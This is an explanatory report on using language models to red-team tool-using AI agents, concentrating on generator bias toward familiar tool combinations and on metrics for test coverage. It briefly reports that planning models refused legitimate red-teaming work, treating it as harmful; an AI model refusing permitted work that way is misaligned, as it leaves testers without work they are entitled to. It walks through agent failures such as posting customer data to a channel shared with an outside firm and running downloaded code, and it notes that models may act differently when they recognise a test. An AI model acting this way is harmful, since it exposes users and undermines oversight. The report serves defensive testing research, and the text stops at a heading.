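# Limits of using language models to find failures in tool-using agents: familiar patterns and the coverage of new tool combinations

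## How language models are used to test agents, and how large the space of tool combinations is

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools over several steps. A tool is one operation the model can call, such as sending an email or reading a file. A service is an application, such as Gmail or the ticket tracker Jira, that supplies a group of tools. Before releasing an agent, developers look for situations in which it might do harm, and they now use another language model to generate many of these situations. That model may repeatedly generate combinations of tools that were common in its training data, leaving unusual interactions between services untested.

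### Agents, tools and services

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026), a study of security flaws in 20 open-source agents, describes how an agent runs. The model takes in the user's request, selects a tool, fills in the arguments and uses the tool's output to select the next call. Unlike a conventional script, which fixes the order of operations in advance, an agent chooses the order as it goes, so the same request can lead to different calls on different runs.

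Many tools also have side effects, such as changing a file, updating a database record, or sending a message. One tool's output can become another's input, as when a search tool returns a web address and a download tool uses it. Tools can also connect through storage, as when one tool writes a file and another runs it several steps later.

Most services now connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released in November 2024. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) compares it to USB-C, one plug for many devices. A service's developer writes one MCP server, a program that exposes the service's tools, and any agent with an MCP client can use them. By July 2026, Claude's directory listed over 950 MCP servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

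The public supply of tools is far larger. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over those 16 months, tools that change something in the world, rather than read or analyse data, grew from 27% to 65% of use. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool. Still, people are equipping agents to act, and each user can connect a set of services that no developer has tried together.

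### The testing loop

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its failures before users do. In the automated version, a language model called the generator writes a scenario, which consists of a user request, a starting state of the services and a harm to look for. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, represents a scenario as a triple (u, s₀, h). The agent under test, called the target, receives the request u and works in the starting state s₀, but never sees the harm h. The study also requires that there be a safe way to complete the request, and that the user neither ask for the harm nor authorize it. Such a test therefore examines how an agent handles an honest request rather than whether it would obey a malicious one.

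A scenario often comes with a path, the ordered sequence of tools that the generator planned. The target selects its own calls, so the executed path can differ from the planned one.

Testing the target on live services is risky, because it could send real emails, book real flights or expose personal data. Jung and colleagues used Strands Agents' *ToolSimulator*, which intercepts each tool call and has a language model write the reply. Unlike canned replies, the simulator keeps a shared record of the state, so a change made through one tool shows up when another tool reads the same data.

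Simulated tests are less realistic than real use. Anthropic measured the difference by having a language model choose the more realistic of two transcripts, one from a simulated test and one from real use of its coding agent. It chose the test transcript 4.6% of the time, and 32.8% of the time when the testing model had real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to work with. This gap matters for any result because a target may behave differently if it recognizes a test. The gap is probably wider for unfamiliar services, since a language model with little information about how two services interact may also get the interaction wrong in its simulated replies. A well-chosen scenario could then miss a real failure or produce a spurious one.

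Next a judge, usually also a language model, reads the record of calls and decides whether harm occurred. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that an agent rarely has one correct output to compare against, only a range of acceptable behavior. Judges seem to agree more when the question is narrower. In *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026), each scenario came with concrete criteria, such as a particular call going to the wrong recipient, and two different models agreed on whether harm occurred in 92.1% of 178 attempts. Jung and colleagues asked more broadly whether material harm occurred, whether the condition behind it was plausible, and whether every user request stayed benign. Their two judges disagreed on 15% to 30% of scenarios, depending on the target. The study counts a scenario as harmful only when both judges accept all three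 points.

Finally, some testers feed the judge's verdict back to the generator. Dingeto and Leeney's generator gets up to five attempts at a scenario and can use the judge's comments on earlier attempts. Others skip this step and generate a fixed batch of scenarios.

Loops of this kind are routine. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* is an open-source toolkit in which models act as auditor, target and judge. The auditor starts from a short written seed, which can be supplied by the developer or chosen from the more than 170 included in the toolkit. It then invents a user and drives a conversation of up to 30 turns. Anthropic explains that the auditor can also create tools, write their results and roll the conversation back to try a different approach. Petri began at Anthropic, which has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute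 made it a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research.

Developers use these results when deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on an automated behavioral audit to compare the new model with its predecessors. If the auditor doesn't invent a certain kind of test, the developer may therefore lack evidence about that kind of situation, although the assessment also draws on monitoring of real use and on outside testers.

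### A billing request that ends in a leak

Jung and colleagues describe one case from start to finish. A user asks the agent to reconcile a customer's disputed annual subscription. The agent has to check the corrected charge and the refunds, look up the order and the ticket behind the dispute, and then write the billing team a short summary that closes the case. The task involves four services: Stripe for payments, WooCommerce for shop orders, Jira for tickets and Slack for workplace chat. The complication in the starting state is that the company shares the Slack channel for the summary with an external collections firm.

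The planned path has 12 steps. The agent starts in Stripe with the product and its prices, creates a payment intent (Stripe's record of a payment to collect), and then goes through the charges, the refunds and the payment intent again. Next come the WooCommerce orders, the customer record in Stripe, and the issues and users in Jira. In the last two steps, the agent looks up Slack channels and posts one message where the collections firm can read it. The message contains the customer's identity, contact and address details, purchases, payments, refunds and internal ticket details.

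No single call in this sequence reveals the failure. The user asked for the refund and order lookups and for a summary to be posted to Slack. The final call contains the customer's data, but it would be routine if only the billing team could read the channel. The channel lookup may show that outsiders are present, but nothing has leaked at that point. To see the harm, someone has to consider the message's contents and the channel's membership together.

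Wu and colleagues describe a failure with a different structure. A user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug, and the agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step suits the task, but together they cause the agent to run a stranger's text as code. Each step uses the output of the one before, whereas in the billing case many of the lookups are independent and the harm comes from combining their results in one message.

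Two of the 12 calls in the billing path, fetching the customer record and posting to the shared channel, might be enough to expose the same weakness. Jung and colleagues do not report a shortened version of the scenario, so the case shows that a long path can end in harm, but not that a tester needs long paths to find that harm.

### Counting the combinations

The simulated environment in *X-AgentRed* has 914 tools in 30 services, which gives 914 × 913 = 834,482 ordered pairs of different tools. Order matters because reading a file before deleting it is not the same as trying to read it afterward. There are 914 × 913 × 912 = 761,047,584 ordered triples, and about 3 × 10³⁵ sequences of 12 different tools, the length of the billing path.

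Against this, each testing method produced 250 scenarios per target. That comparison is a little unfair to the testers, because a long path contains many pairs at once. Twelve different tools in a row contain 66 ordered pairs, if tools need not be neighbors to count, and 220 ordered triples. Suppose all 250 scenarios were that long and never repeated a pair or a triple:

| Combination | Possible | Most that 250 such paths could contain | Share |
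|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered pairs of tools | 834,482 | 16,500 | 2.0% |
| Ordered triples of tools | 761,047,584 | 55,000 | 0.007% |

So even a perfectly spread set of tests would leave 98% of tool pairs untested. Coverage could be much higher if counted by pairs of services, because thirty services form only 870 ordered pairs, and 250 scenarios with several services each could plausibly reach most of them.

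The tools are also unevenly distributed across services. Jira has 125 of the 914 tools, while the clock has one. About one in four pairs of different tools chosen uniformly at random would include a Jira tool. The space of combinations grows quickly, since a new service with 20 tools would add 36,940 ordered pairs.

Most of these combinations are meaningless. For example, an agent can read the time and then list a customer's refunds, but the first call contributes nothing to the second. Wu and colleagues warn that naive exploration wastes its budget on such sequences. The number of meaningful combinations is unknown, and the available estimates measure different things.

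Jung and colleagues had a language model mark every case in which one tool's effect could supply what another tool needs. The model marked 29,367 such links, about 3.5% of the ordered pairs. This count depends on one model's labels, and a link does not guarantee that the second call will work. The count can also miss pairs that matter, since two lookups with no link between them can still contribute to the same leak. Wu and colleagues found a much smaller number, 2,388 candidate chains from 998 tools, but they searched only within each of their 20 applications and only for chains ending in certain high-risk operations, such as running code.

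Even with a list of meaningful paths, testers would still need to design tests for each one. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, call the space of valid test cases combinatorially large, because each case also needs a realistic request that fits the environment and can bring out unsafe behavior. The same tools can be safe under one request and unsafe under another. For example, an agent may handle a payment correctly when a name search returns one person, but silently pick the wrong person when it returns two. One safe run through a path is therefore only weak evidence that the path is safe. Huo and colleagues also find no widely accepted standard for when testers have tested an agent enough.

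### The claim and its three questions

With so few tests for so many possibilities, the generator's choice of tests matters a great deal. Jung and colleagues write in their abstract that generation "is biased toward patterns learned during training, potentially favoring familiar tool combinations", and so explores new interactions between services too little. In their introduction, they more cautiously call this "a potential source of bias". They expect the problem to be worst for new services, whose interactions barely appear in training data. They cite no experiment for these concerns, which motivate their own method of picking paths from a map of tool dependencies.

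Chen and colleagues make a similar complaint about existing safety benchmarks. They write that prompting tends to surface "obvious and well-anticipated failure patterns" and leaves valid but rare scenarios untested. Of the two groups, only Jung and colleagues attribute the problem to training data.

The claim raises three questions that have to be answered separately. The first is whether the generator concentrates on certain tools and paths. A tester can check this from the output alone by counting how often each one appears and comparing the counts with a baseline. Without the baseline, the counts could mislead, because a generator that used Jira in a quarter of its two-tool scenarios would only match the random draw above.

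It is much harder to establish whether familiarity from training is the cause. A generator might favor email and chat because they were common in its training data, because the developer's examples featured them, or because they are natural places for information to leak. Counting tools cannot separate these explanations. That would require varying how familiar the tools are while keeping the rest of the test the same.

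Developers most need to know whether this concentration causes testers to miss failures. It could be harmless, or even sensible, if most failures occur in common combinations. The billing leak, for example, involves payments, tickets and chat, a fairly ordinary combination. Jung and colleagues report more harmful scenarios and wider tool coverage for their method than for two that rely on a model's own proposals, but the methods differ in several ways, so familiarity may not explain the gap. To show that favoring familiar combinations causes testers to miss failures, a study would need to find failures in unfamiliar combinations that a prompted generator misses when given the same effort.

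## Why a model's test ideas cluster around familiar patterns

The generator produces some kinds of scenario far more often than others that are equally possible, which is called generation bias. Several stages of a language model's training could cause this bias. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to produce answers that people or other models rate highly.

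Most of the evidence that models favor familiar patterns comes from general text, such as metaphors, poems and one-word answers. The evidence on tools comes mainly from tasks in which an agent picks one of several interchangeable tools to fulfill a given request. A test generator instead combines tools and invents the request itself. The existing evidence therefore makes a bias toward familiar test ideas plausible but doesn't measure it directly.

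### What pretraining contributes

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and comes to give high probability to sequences that resemble what it has often read. Suppose many documents describe looking up a contact and then sending an email, but almost none describe checking a car's location and then issuing a refund. Test ideas sampled from the model will include the first sequence far more often than the second.

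A model's top answer is often not the most common word. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 language models 96 short questions, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Within a category, words that are more frequent in large text collections tended to be given as answers more often, but the correlation was weak (0.30 on average). The models' top answer was the most frequent of the candidate words in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, "potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but 92% of the 828 vegetable answers were "carrot" and only 4 were "potato".

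The models may have learned which vegetable people name as an example, rather than which one they mention most. If test generators work the same way, a list of the most popular services would poorly predict which ones they choose most often.

### How a taste for typical text sharpens the distribution

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that human raters make the concentration worse. Psychologists have found that people tend to like and trust text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters show this typicality bias, preference training will reward text for being typical.

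To test this, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then used a base model, one that has only been pretrained, to calculate how likely each answer was. Raters tended to find the likelier answer more helpful. The estimated weight of typicality, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. Some of this may reflect real quality, because the likelier of two equally correct answers may also be clearer.

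The derivation in *Verbalized Sampling* shows what such a bias does to the trained model. Write p₀(y) for the probability that the reference model, the one that enters preference training, gives to an answer y. Write Q(y) for the answer's true quality. Leaving out random noise, the reward is

R(y) = Q(y) + α log p₀(y)

Training looks for the probabilities p(y) that give the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This problem has a known solution:

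p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". Substituting the reward turns the typicality term into exp((α/β) log p₀(y)), which equals p₀(y) raised to the power α/β. Therefore

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(Q(y)/β)

Among answers of equal quality, the last factor is the same and cancels out, so the trained model samples each answer in proportion to its reference probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. When α is positive, this exponent is greater than 1, so training shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones.

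This example uses three equally good tool chains with invented probabilities. The exponent is 2 when α equals β and 5 when α is four times β.

| Tool chain | Reference model | Exponent 2 | Exponent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a contact, send an email | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Read a ticket, post to a chat | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Read a car's location, issue a refund | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

With an exponent of 2, the calculation squares the probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then divides each by their sum, 0.46. In a batch of 250 scenarios, the third chain would appear about 25 times under the reference model, 5 times with an exponent of 2, and probably never with an exponent of 5.

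The real exponent for a given generator is unknown. It can't be calculated from the estimates of α above, because the researchers measured likelihood per token, but the formula uses the probability of a whole answer. The value of β also varies by developer. The result assumes that training reaches the best solution and that the answers are equally good. If the reward favored original tests strongly enough, the quality term could cancel the effect.

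The HelpSteer ratings are for answers in general, not for tool chains. The mechanism could still apply to test generation, where many scenarios are about equally good and typicality can determine which one the model picks. To counter this effect, Zhang and colleagues prompt a model for several answers with their probabilities.

### How alike models' answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured repetition in models' answers to 100 open-ended requests from real users. They tested more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that add a lot of randomness. The researchers converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and compared the answers in pairs.

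When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

Part of this similarity arises because two answers to the same request share a topic, vocabulary and format even when their ideas differ, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They sorted many of the original answers by idea and compared only those with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests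 suggested. Neither study had human answers to the same requests, so we can't tell from them whether people's answers would have been more varied.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. The others included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. If a model's test ideas were distributed this way, with one dominant idea and many rare ones, the model could produce unusual scenarios but would seldom do so by default.

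One-word answers avoid the problem with embeddings because exact matching is enough to compare them. In 28 of Parikh's 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the models' answers. Oak, for example, made up 95% of the answers for trees. When asked only to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

Parikh also compared the models' answers with people's in 20 of the categories. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, compared with 36% of people's first answers, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. The gap is large, but the comparison is rough because the people were American undergraduates from around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could.

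Parikh's results suggest that adding a second generator may help less than expected. When models didn't give the most common answer, ketchup, they tended to give the same alternative. Mustard made up 91% of the other condiments.

Longer texts leave more room for models to differ. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) collected 1.1 million poems from 16 open models. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of the rhymes, depending on the model, compared with 12% in a much smaller collection of published human poems. But the patterns differed between model families. Gemma 3 models used the word "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. A test scenario with a dozen tool calls may be more like a poem than a single word, so generators from different families could miss different failures.

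The choice of generator therefore matters. Jung and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to generate scenarios for all three methods they compared, and that model was among the most conventional in Parikh's census. Parikh scored each model by how surprising its answers were given the other models' answers, where one extra bit means that the answers are half as likely. Opus 4.8 scored 1.21 bits on a scale from 1.00 to 5.30, and the 53 models from leading US labs averaged 1.54. This low score is a reason to repeat the comparison with a less conventional generator, although it covers only one-word answers and does not prove that the model's tool chains are repetitive too.

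### Where in training the variety disappears

Researchers disagree about which training stage contributes most to this clustering. The answer affects what a developer could do about it, since changing a later stage costs much less than repeating pretraining.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open Olmo 3 models through each stage of post-training, which is all the training after pretraining. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics and stories, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version learned from the written reasoning of two other models, and the Instruct version from a broader mix of sources. RL-Zero went from the base model to reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, without supervised fine-tuning or preference training.

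| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | only stage | 93% |

The changes are in percentage points of the base model's variety. Instruct was trained from the Think version that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so training on the broader mix restored some of the variety that version had lost. So the same sequence of methods removed variety at different stages, depending on the training data.

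The typicality formula can explain at most part of these results. It describes training against a reward, but the largest losses came earlier, when the models were only imitating examples. The Instruct version lost another 23 points in preference training, although some of its preference data came from GPT models acting as judges rather than from human raters.

Some loss of variety is also welcome. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss of variety remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems. The rest came from the models making fewer mistakes, which left less variety among the wrong answers. Likewise, a generator that stops proposing impossible tool chains becomes less varied without becoming a worse tester.

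Earlier studies disagree about which stage of training narrows a model's answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training removed it. Parikh cites two studies that found the favored answers already present in base models. Parikh's own tests support the view that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both contribute. In the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3.1, the share of answers that matched the other models' favorite rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, and changed little after that.

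Part of that jump came from learning to answer questions at all, because a base model often just continues the text. To separate out this effect, Parikh looked at the probabilities that base models gave to about six leading answers per category. The base models already ranked the favorite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Supervised fine-tuning did not raise this share in the 32-billion-parameter model, but it did give the favorite more probability. In most cases, pretraining seems to supply the favorite, and later training makes the model choose it more consistently.

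Later training can also create new favorites. The same OLMo base model never picked "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning it picked the word 14% of the time. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In the examples that teach tool use, a made-up random-word tool returns it more often than any other word. This correlation doesn't prove that those examples caused the habit. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story pattern, a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Examples of tool use that feature the same few services could also give a generator favorite tools, though neither study tested this.

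A model's answers can become more varied after pretraining. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 models come from the same pretraining run, but Parikh found that V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared four small models with human survey respondents and programmers. Before fine-tuning, three of the models gave matching survey answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did, and the programming solutions ranged from less varied than the human ones to more varied. Fine-tuning on enough human data moved the models closer to the human level of variety, whether they started below or above it.

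A developer could train a generator to do this, but would need a representative collection of test scenarios. If the collection contained mostly email and chat scenarios, the generator would reproduce that bias.

### Gaps that come from the prompt or from refusals

A generator can also concentrate on a few tools because its instructions direct it to them. TRACE, one of the methods in Jung and colleagues' comparison, breaks a harmful task into smaller subtasks. Its ten most-used tools accounted for 48.9% of its tool use, but the tasks the researchers gave it already named pairs of tools, one to supply the data and one to receive it. The concentration is therefore at least partly a result of how the researchers wrote the input, and the 48.9% figure alone is not strong evidence of generation bias.

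STAC, the other prompted method, has a model combine harmless-looking tool calls into harmful chains. Its ten most-used tools accounted for 43.2% of tool use. The model had more freedom here, but the study did not vary the prompt or the familiarity of the tools. A tester could begin to separate their effects by running the same generator with different examples, with rewritten tool descriptions, and with the tool list in a new order each time. If the most-used tools change, the prompt is at least partly responsible.

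Some tests are missing because the generator refuses to write them. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a system in which one model plans and runs attacks on another. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote the study behind it, said that the planning model sometimes refused legitimate work because it treated the tester's goal as harmful. Models with the most safety training declined to write tests on sensitive subjects such as self-harm and chemical or biological weapons, so the study used Kimi 2.5 as both attacker and judge.

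Gaps caused by a model's refusals depend on the type of harm, not on how familiar the tools are. They could still lower tool coverage, the share of available tools that testing calls at least once. If a generator avoids scenarios about patients in danger, it may leave some healthcare tools untested. Asking for more unusual tool combinations will not help if the model refuses to write about the subject. Testers can find this problem by recording refusals and sorting them by harm and service. Refusals may be less likely for tests built around an honest user request, but the generator still has to plan how that request leads to harm.

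Dheekonda also said that skilled people still outperform the system on "novel exploit chains" and in areas with little history of attacks. We would expect this if the familiarity explanation is right. But it is one practitioner's judgment, and nobody had formally compared the system with human experts.

### When the target has its own favorites

The target agent also affects which tools a test reaches. A generator may plan a sequence of calls that includes an unfamiliar tool, but the target may instead call a familiar one that does the same job. Anyone who counts only the executed calls would then wrongly attribute that choice to the generator.

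*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured such preferences directly in seven models. The researchers assembled ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as five weather services, and wrote 100 requests for each group that any of its tools could handle. They rotated the list so that each tool came first once for every request. Depending on the model, 25% to 37% of choices would have had to go to other tools for an even split. Most of the models favored the same tools, so switching to a different target model would not necessarily bring the neglected ones into use.

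A tool's place in the list can matter even more. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave two small OpenAI models pairs of tools with identical descriptions. The models picked the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second. Praise in a tool's description raised its selection rate by about 43 points. A generator that reads a long list of tools before writing a scenario could have the same bias, and its favorites might just be the tools near the top.

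Names seem to matter less than parameters when a model chooses a tool. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) reports a clear effect of the tool's name in only 6 of 29 comparisons. The name of the MCP server had a clear effect in 19 of 29, but a smaller one than the tool's parameters. When tools for creating an issue differed only in name, four models chose the first one listed in 79% to 96% of trials. These results count against the simplest version of the familiarity explanation, in which a model picks a tool because it recognizes the name. Familiarity with a whole service or a sequence of actions could still matter.

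In Jung and colleagues' study, the targets' preferences probably explain little of STAC's low coverage. All four targets received the same 250 STAC scenarios, and each called between 12.4% and 15.1% of the 914 tools. If the targets' habits had been the main limit, coverage would probably have varied more between targets. The narrow range suggests that the scenarios themselves kept the targets from using most of the tools, although the targets may have shared the same habits and one of them could see only 256 tools at a time.

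The most direct evidence that training exposure affects tool choice comes from another experiment by Blankenstein and colleagues. They continued pretraining a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens filled with the description of a single tool, and this strengthened the model's bias among interchangeable tools. So repeated exposure can shift which tool a model picks, at least when the exposure is this heavy. They did not ask the model to invent scenarios or combine services. A similar experiment could train a test generator on text about one pair of services and then count how often that pair appears in its tests.

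## Measuring which tools and paths have been tested

To find out whether a generator favors some combinations of tools, a tester has to count what the generated scenarios cover. Different ways of counting can lead to very different conclusions about the same tests. A set of tests may call every tool but miss most pairs of tools, and one published diversity score can rise when the tester deletes half the tests.

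To see the differences, suppose an agent has three services with two tools each. In mail, it can look up a contact (A) or send an email (B). In the drive, it can read a file (C) or share one (D). In the calendar, it can list events (E) or create one (F). A tester runs ten scenarios, and the agent makes two tool calls in each.

| Path | What the agent does | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| AB | Looks up a contact, then sends an email | 5 |
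| CD | Reads a file, then shares one | 2 |
| EF | Lists events, then creates one | 1 |
| CB | Reads a file, then sends an email | 1 |
| EB | Lists events, then sends an email | 1 |

### Counting tools

The simplest measure is tool coverage:

tool coverage = tools called at least once ÷ tools available

The ten runs call all six tools, so tool coverage is 100%. The measure is easy to calculate and reveals tools that testing has missed, but it doesn't reflect how tools are combined or what inputs they receive. Three runs, AB, CD and EF, would also score 100%, even though the agent never carries information from one service to another. Bhardwaj points out in *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for checking whether a change has made an agent worse, that a tool called once with a trivial input counts as much as one called with many different inputs.

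Coverage also rises with the number and length of the runs. Jung and colleagues built an environment with 914 tools. If each run uses two tools, 250 runs can reach at most 500 of them, or 55%. With four tools per run, they could in principle reach all 914. A fair comparison of two generators therefore needs the same number of runs and paths of similar length.

Other measures describe how evenly the tests use the tools. Jung and colleagues report the ten most-used tools' share of all tool use. They count each tool at most once per run, so that an agent stuck in a loop doesn't distort the result, then divide the sum of the ten largest counts by the sum of all the counts. The example has only six tools, so we use the top two instead. B appears in seven runs and A in five, so together they account for 12 of the 20 uses, or 60%. If all six tools were used equally, any two would account for 33%.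 This share is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether the remaining tools are used equally or some are never used.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, takes every tool into account. Sort the N tools from least to most used and call their counts x₁ to x_N. Then

G = 2 × (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + N·x_N) ÷ (N × total uses) − (N + 1) ÷ N

The counts in the example are 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 7. The weighted sum is 90, so G = 180/120 − 7/6 = 0.33. A score of 0 means all tools are used equally. The maximum for six tools is 5/6, which occurs when one tool gets all the use.

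The Gini coefficient has to include unused tools, each with a count of zero. If a tester leaves them out, a generator that calls ten tools equally often and never calls 904 others gets a coefficient of 0, which means perfectly even use. With the zeros included, a generator that calls a share c of the tools can't have a coefficient below 1 − c. STAC, one of the prompted methods that Jung and colleagues tested, called 13.9% of the tools on average, so its coefficient would be at least 0.86 however evenly it called those tools.

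Entropy is another measure of evenness. Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, a toolkit for testing agents with simulated customers, calculate it from qᵢ, the share of all calls that go to tool i:

distribution entropy = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ ÷ log₂ N

This score runs from 0, when the agent calls only one tool, to 1, when it calls all of them equally. The example scores 0.90, which looks close to perfect even though half of the runs follow the same path. Neither entropy nor the Gini coefficient measures which tools appear together. A test set that ran AB, CD and EF equally often would get a perfect score on both, even though no run would cross from one service to another.

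### Counting pairs and larger combinations

Pair coverage is the share of possible two-tool combinations that occur together in at least one run. With N tools there are N(N − 1)/2 unordered pairs, or N(N − 1) if order matters. To count only pairs that cross services, subtract the pairs within each service. The ten runs contain five different pairs, but the score depends on which pairs the tester counts as possible:

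| What counts as a pair | Covered | Possible | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two services | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Two tools, in any order | 5 | 15 | 33% |
| Two tools, in order | 5 | 30 | 17% |
| Two tools from different services, in any order | 2 | 12 | 17% |
| Two tools from different services, in order | 2 | 24 | 8% |

Looking at pairs of services shows most clearly what is missing, because no run combines the drive with the calendar. But it also hides many gaps. For example, the drive and mail count as covered after a single run, CB, even though the agent has never looked up a contact and then shared a file with that person.

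Cross-service coverage is the figure most relevant to concerns about unfamiliar interactions between services. In Jung and colleagues' environment, about 94% of the 834,482 ordered pairs of tools span two services. Testing each service thoroughly on its own would therefore cover at most about 6% of the pairs.

In longer paths, a pair can mean two consecutive tools or any two tools in order. In a run ABC, counting consecutive tools gives AB and BC, while counting any two in order adds AC. The wider rule makes more sense for leaks. In the billing case, the agent fetched the customer's record several steps before it posted the message to the shared channel, so counting only consecutive tools would miss the pair that exposed the data. But the wider rule also counts pairs of tools whose uses in the run are unrelated.

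The same idea extends to combinations of any size t, and software testers call this t-way coverage. With six tools there are 20 sets of three, and the ten runs cover none of them because each run has only two calls. A run that uses k different tools covers k(k − 1)/2 pairs and k(k − 1)(k − 2)/6 sets of three.

In conventional software, t-way coverage refers to settings rather than tools. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system with a choice of operating system, browser, network and database. A two-way combination is a pair of values, such as Linux and Firefox, and a covering array is a set of tests that includes every valid combination of a chosen size. The paper cites Kuhn and colleagues' studies of fault reports, in which two-way tests could detect over 70% of faults and three-way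 tests about 90%. Those figures are a reason to start with pairs, but they come from ordinary programs. An agent's failure may also depend on the wording of the request or on who can read a channel.

Applying the conventional definition directly to agents can make testing look more thorough than it is. Suppose a tester treats each tool as a setting with two values, used and unused. Each of the 15 pairs of tools then has four combinations: both used, only the first, only the second, and neither. The ten runs cover 47 of these 60 combinations, or 78%, but the agent used both tools in only five of the 47.

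Testing larger combinations quickly becomes impractical. *STELLAR* (2026), a method for testing applications built on language models, varies features of the test input rather than tools. It found a full coverage matrix infeasible for its larger set of features, so it uses four-way combinations as a baseline.

### Planned and executed paths

A tester can calculate any of these measures from the paths the generator planned or from those the target executed. Suppose the generator wrote one of the five AB scenarios as a request to invite a colleague to lunch. It planned for the agent to create a calendar event (F) and then send an email (B), but the agent looked up the colleague's address and sent an email without creating an event. The planned paths would then cover six of the 15 unordered pairs, and the executed paths only five.

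Planned paths are better evidence of generation bias than executed paths, which also depend on which tools the target tends to choose. Executed paths show what the tests exercised. If the two differ greatly, the scenarios may be unrealistic, the target may tend to choose other tools, or an early step may have failed.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, measured this gap in ten workflows in which several agents share the work. They extracted the permitted connections from each workflow's code, meaning which tools each agent may call and which agents it may hand over to. A language model then wrote scenarios aimed at each connection, with a limited number of rewrites when a scenario missed. The plans covered every connection by design, but when the agents ran, they made 54 of the 75 planned kinds of tool call (72%) and 36 of the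 48 planned handovers (75%).

The same study counts a restriction on tool calls as tested only if the record contains an attempt, a refusal or a block. In a customer service workflow, for example, only the seat-booking agent may change a passenger's seat. If the agent that sorts incoming requests never tries to change one, that alone doesn't count as a test. Without this rule, a tester could count every restriction as covered after running unrelated scenarios.

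Recording the executed path is straightforward. *VeriGrey* (2026) describes a thin logging layer around each tool that records its name and inputs at every call. But published comparisons sometimes mix declared and executed paths. Jung and colleagues had the tool sequences for their own method and for STAC. For TRACE, the other prompted method, they took the figures for tools and services from declared paths and the number of calls from execution. TRACE's 48.9% share for its ten most common tools is therefore not strictly comparable with STAC's 43.2%.

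### Comparing whole paths

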